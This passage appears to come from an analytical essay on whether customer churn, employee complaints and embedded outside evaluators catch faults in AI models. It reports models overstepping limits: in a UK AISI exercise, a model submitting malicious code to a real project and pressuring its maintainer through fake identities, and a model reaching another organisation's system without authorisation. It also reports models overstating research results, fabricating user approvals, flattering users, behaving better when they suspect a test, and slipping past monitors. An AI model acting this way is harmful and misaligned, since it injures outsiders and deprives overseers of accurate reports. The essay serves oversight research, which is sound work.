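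OpenAI faced a slower loss of customers later that year. On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red", an emergency effort to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 did well against it. Goldman (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. According to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

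ChatGPT's share could have fallen without people leaving. If the total number of users grew by more than about 53% that year, ChatGPT gained users. So OpenAI may have been reacting less to lost customers than to new users who chose Gemini, and those people had no complaints about ChatGPT to pass on.

OpenAI responded to the alarm by postponing its advertising plans, holding daily calls and moving people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said a big part of the effort was to speed up improvement in certain areas of the models, Fortune (2025) reported. In his memo, Altman asked for better speed, reliability and personalization, and for a chatbot that could handle a wider range of questions, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Turley wanted ChatGPT to feel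 "more intuitive and personal".

None of those aims is plainly about honesty. Reliability could include fewer false statements or just mean fewer outages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) noted that Altman hadn't specified which fixes should come first. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* pointed out that OpenAI had also faced months of criticism over failures of ChatGPT's safety guardrails. OpenAI may have been working on those separately. But most of the reported priorities were things that make people enjoy a product and come back to it. Personalization could make a chatbot more useful, or better at telling each user what they want to hear.

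A company could learn which behavior its customers reward by comparing cancellations with what the model did. It could use an automated judge like Transluce's to identify customers whose coding assistant had falsely claimed to test something, then see how many of them canceled over the next three months. It would need to compare them with customers who used the assistant about as much, because heavy users see more false claims and may also be less likely to leave. If the customers who got false claims canceled more often, the company would have a commercial reason to fix the fault. If they canceled less often, perhaps because their work had seemed finished, the company would be making money from the fault, and cancellations wouldn't push it to fix the fault.

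## Which faults escape both employees' complaints and customer churn?

Customers and employees mostly act on faults that bother them. Flattery can escape both complaints and churn because people enjoy it. A model can also harm somebody who has never used it, or overstate a result that nobody checks. Other faults can escape because the model works with no person watching, or because it is used only inside the lab and has no customers who could leave.

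### Harm to people who aren't users

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In one run the model targeted a real software project unrelated to the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

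AISI concluded that the model did all this to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete by permitted means, but the model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A user who had set a similar task and wanted only the data might never have objected, because if the attack had worked, the model could have returned the data. AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and not because of the exercise's result. A company that found such an attack in its own logs might also keep quiet for fear of legal trouble. Many users would have had nothing to discover, since Mythos 5 took unsanctioned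 actions in only nine of its 43 runs.

The maintainer had good reason to object, but had no subscription to cancel and no colleagues at Anthropic. Hirschman wrote that the "voice of the nonconsumer" can supplement competition, since people who don't buy a product can still protest about what it does to them. But they have to know whose product it is, and people can't tell from a fake account which model is behind it or who is running it. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the people the model had contacted. If a less scrupulous user had said nothing, the maintainer would have had suspicious code and nobody to complain to.

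*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the episode in a simulation. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the maintainer or let it carry on. When asked, it usually answered, after about four pieces of evidence, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when allowed to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

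A cautious customer could therefore have asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable, received a good answer, and still learned little about what the model would do halfway through a long task. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did much better in the replay. The researchers suspect this was partly because it more often noted in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether awareness of testing or better training explains the improvement in newer models. The answer matters because users have little reason to report this kind of fault, so labs depend on tests to find it. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass.

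### Research results that look better than they are

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a method of training AI. Human researchers had recently developed a good method that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

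Epoch could compare the models' methods with one it knew worked. A lab that gives an agent a new research question has no such method to compare against. The researcher who set the task might read only the write-up. A colleague who later builds on the result and doesn't get the promised gain might notice, but might also blame their own code. Customers see none of this research. At most, the next model they get is slightly worse than it could have been, and they can't tell.

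A lab will probably follow up the most promising results, and overstating a result makes it look more promising. Suppose agents test 100 ideas. Ten improve training by 3%, and the agents report this accurately. The other 90 do nothing, but the agents report a 5% gain for ten of them. A lab that pursues the ten largest reported gains will choose all ten false ones and drop every idea that works. It will eventually learn that the ideas it chose don't work, but by then it will have spent money on ten failed projects, and it may blame the failures only on the difficulty of research.

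The lab could instead rerun 20 of the 100 experiments, chosen at random. It would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one overstated write-up, and would then know to distrust the rest. But somebody would have to approve using chips on 15 or more ideas that looked useless, which is hard to justify when researchers already compete for computing power.

Experts who know a question well can reject a poor answer without redoing all the work behind it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions. The people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The article notes that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and agents do much better on those. Some of Anthropic's staff already worry that relying on Claude is eroding the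 skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, the lab could end up with more overstated results and fewer people able to spot them.

### Work that no person watches

In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark wrote that the vast majority of people he meets at leading labs and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too. Someone who used to find faults by using the model's code may therefore see only the results of another model's check.

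Clark was giving an impression, and there are few solid figures on how much of a lab's work agents do. Google's statement that agents wrote about half of its code covers only code. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it, but the ratings are its own judgments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That 80% is a share of the increase in speed, so people could still be doing most of the work.

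When nobody watches an agent, a serious fault can stay hidden for months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a security test. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company took more than six months to find the incident. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar cases but missed the set of files that contained this one.

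Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Employees could not have done this by reading, since one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts alone at one minute each.

Agents could also report their own mistakes, and a manager can use those reports whether or not they count as voice. They might count, but it is hard to say whether an agent attempts to change anything in Hirschman's sense.

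However, the bad reasoning behind an action can also corrupt the report. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. An error report based on this reasoning would have listed no problem. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the company's own earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Depending on which of the studied models was used, 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so in many runs there would have been no doubts to report.

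A lab could have a separate copy of the model judge each risky step before the agent takes it. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions were better than its conduct, so such a check might have stopped some attacks. But the answers became reliable only after the researchers added evidence that the original summary lacked. Somebody at the lab also still has to act on the warnings. An agent's report may stay in a log, whereas an employee who gets no reply to a bug report can keep raising it with other colleagues.

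### Models that never go on sale

If a lab keeps a model for its own use, there is no customer churn, and only employees can complain. Mythos 5 was close to this case because few customers had access to it and could leave. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

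Employees' complaints ought to count for more when there are no customers to disagree with them, but a few hundred engineers who all use a model for research will try far fewer things than millions of customers would. The lab also has less to fear from faults that outsiders can't see, and may tolerate some that it would have to fix before a public release. For example, Mythos 5's made-up user approvals might seem a minor nuisance to researchers who know to watch for them.

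The consequences can still reach people outside the company, as when an internal test at OpenAI led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a testing group that studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that a badly behaved model inside a company might try to tamper with its successor.

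A fault can also reach customers without any such attempt. An internal model that exaggerates its test results could pass the habit to a later model through reused training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. Customers who complained about the later model would not know where the habit came from.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can look for faults without waiting for a user to become unhappy. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of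 models.

The OpenAI arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

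| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Its own assessments, with its opinion of any redactions | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but not a whole report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one that is internal-only, their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations | A report on released models, with a list of the access OpenAI refused | Confidential information, and every result about internal-only models |
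| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, with an account of what it couldn't assess | Confidential information, and remarks by employees that neither OpenAI nor Apollo's own evidence confirms |

OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it makes less sense for a model that misreports its work, because customers would want to know while they are still relying on it.

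### Do evaluators fill the gap?

METR has helped uncover one fault that no user had reported. Anthropic found the missing transcripts, and with them the January incident, while assembling files to share with METR. The evaluators hadn't read anything yet, but the company had to look through its records more carefully because METR was going to see them.

Evaluators can also compare what a company says in public with what it says privately. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Customers couldn't have made that comparison, and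 an employee with access to both documents would have been taking a risk by publishing it.

Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to complain. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumors, but an employee who noticed that a model seemed slightly off, as GPT-4o's testers did, would have trouble getting that impression into a public report. OpenAI's staff also know that Korbak lost his job in a dispute over how he had communicated with METR.

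The case against relying on evaluators is that they depend on the company's permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, accepts free use of the labs' models, and says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

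METR's free access doesn't look much like a bribe, since METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic and used the access mostly to analyze data for the assessment. The shortage of people is a more serious objection. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the report about Anthropic's progress. A team that small has to rely on software to search the records, and if it uses Claude, it may miss whatever Claude tends to overlook.

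Needing a company's permission can affect evaluators even if the company never withdraws it. METR's separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's security incidents ran for an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic has to consent to any extension, which gives evaluators who hope for one a reason to be tactful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

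Redaction can also remove much of the evidence that makes a report persuasive. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and may redact only in narrow categories, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's progress. Readers learned METR's conclusions and that a lot was missing, and had to take much of the rest on trust.

An evaluator can threaten to leave and explain why, which a captive employee can't do. Anthropic has said publicly that METR is working inside the company, so a sudden departure would be embarrassing, and customers, investors and lawmakers would hear about it. METR's threat is more credible than that of an evaluator with access to only one company, because METR also works with OpenAI and would still have a lab to study.

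Even this threat is weakest for models that never go on sale. Transluce may examine at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but may not publish any results about it. It will send its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, so the committee, not the public, will have to press for any repair. The committee has asked for a release to be delayed before, but a delay would do nothing about a model that OpenAI uses only in-house.
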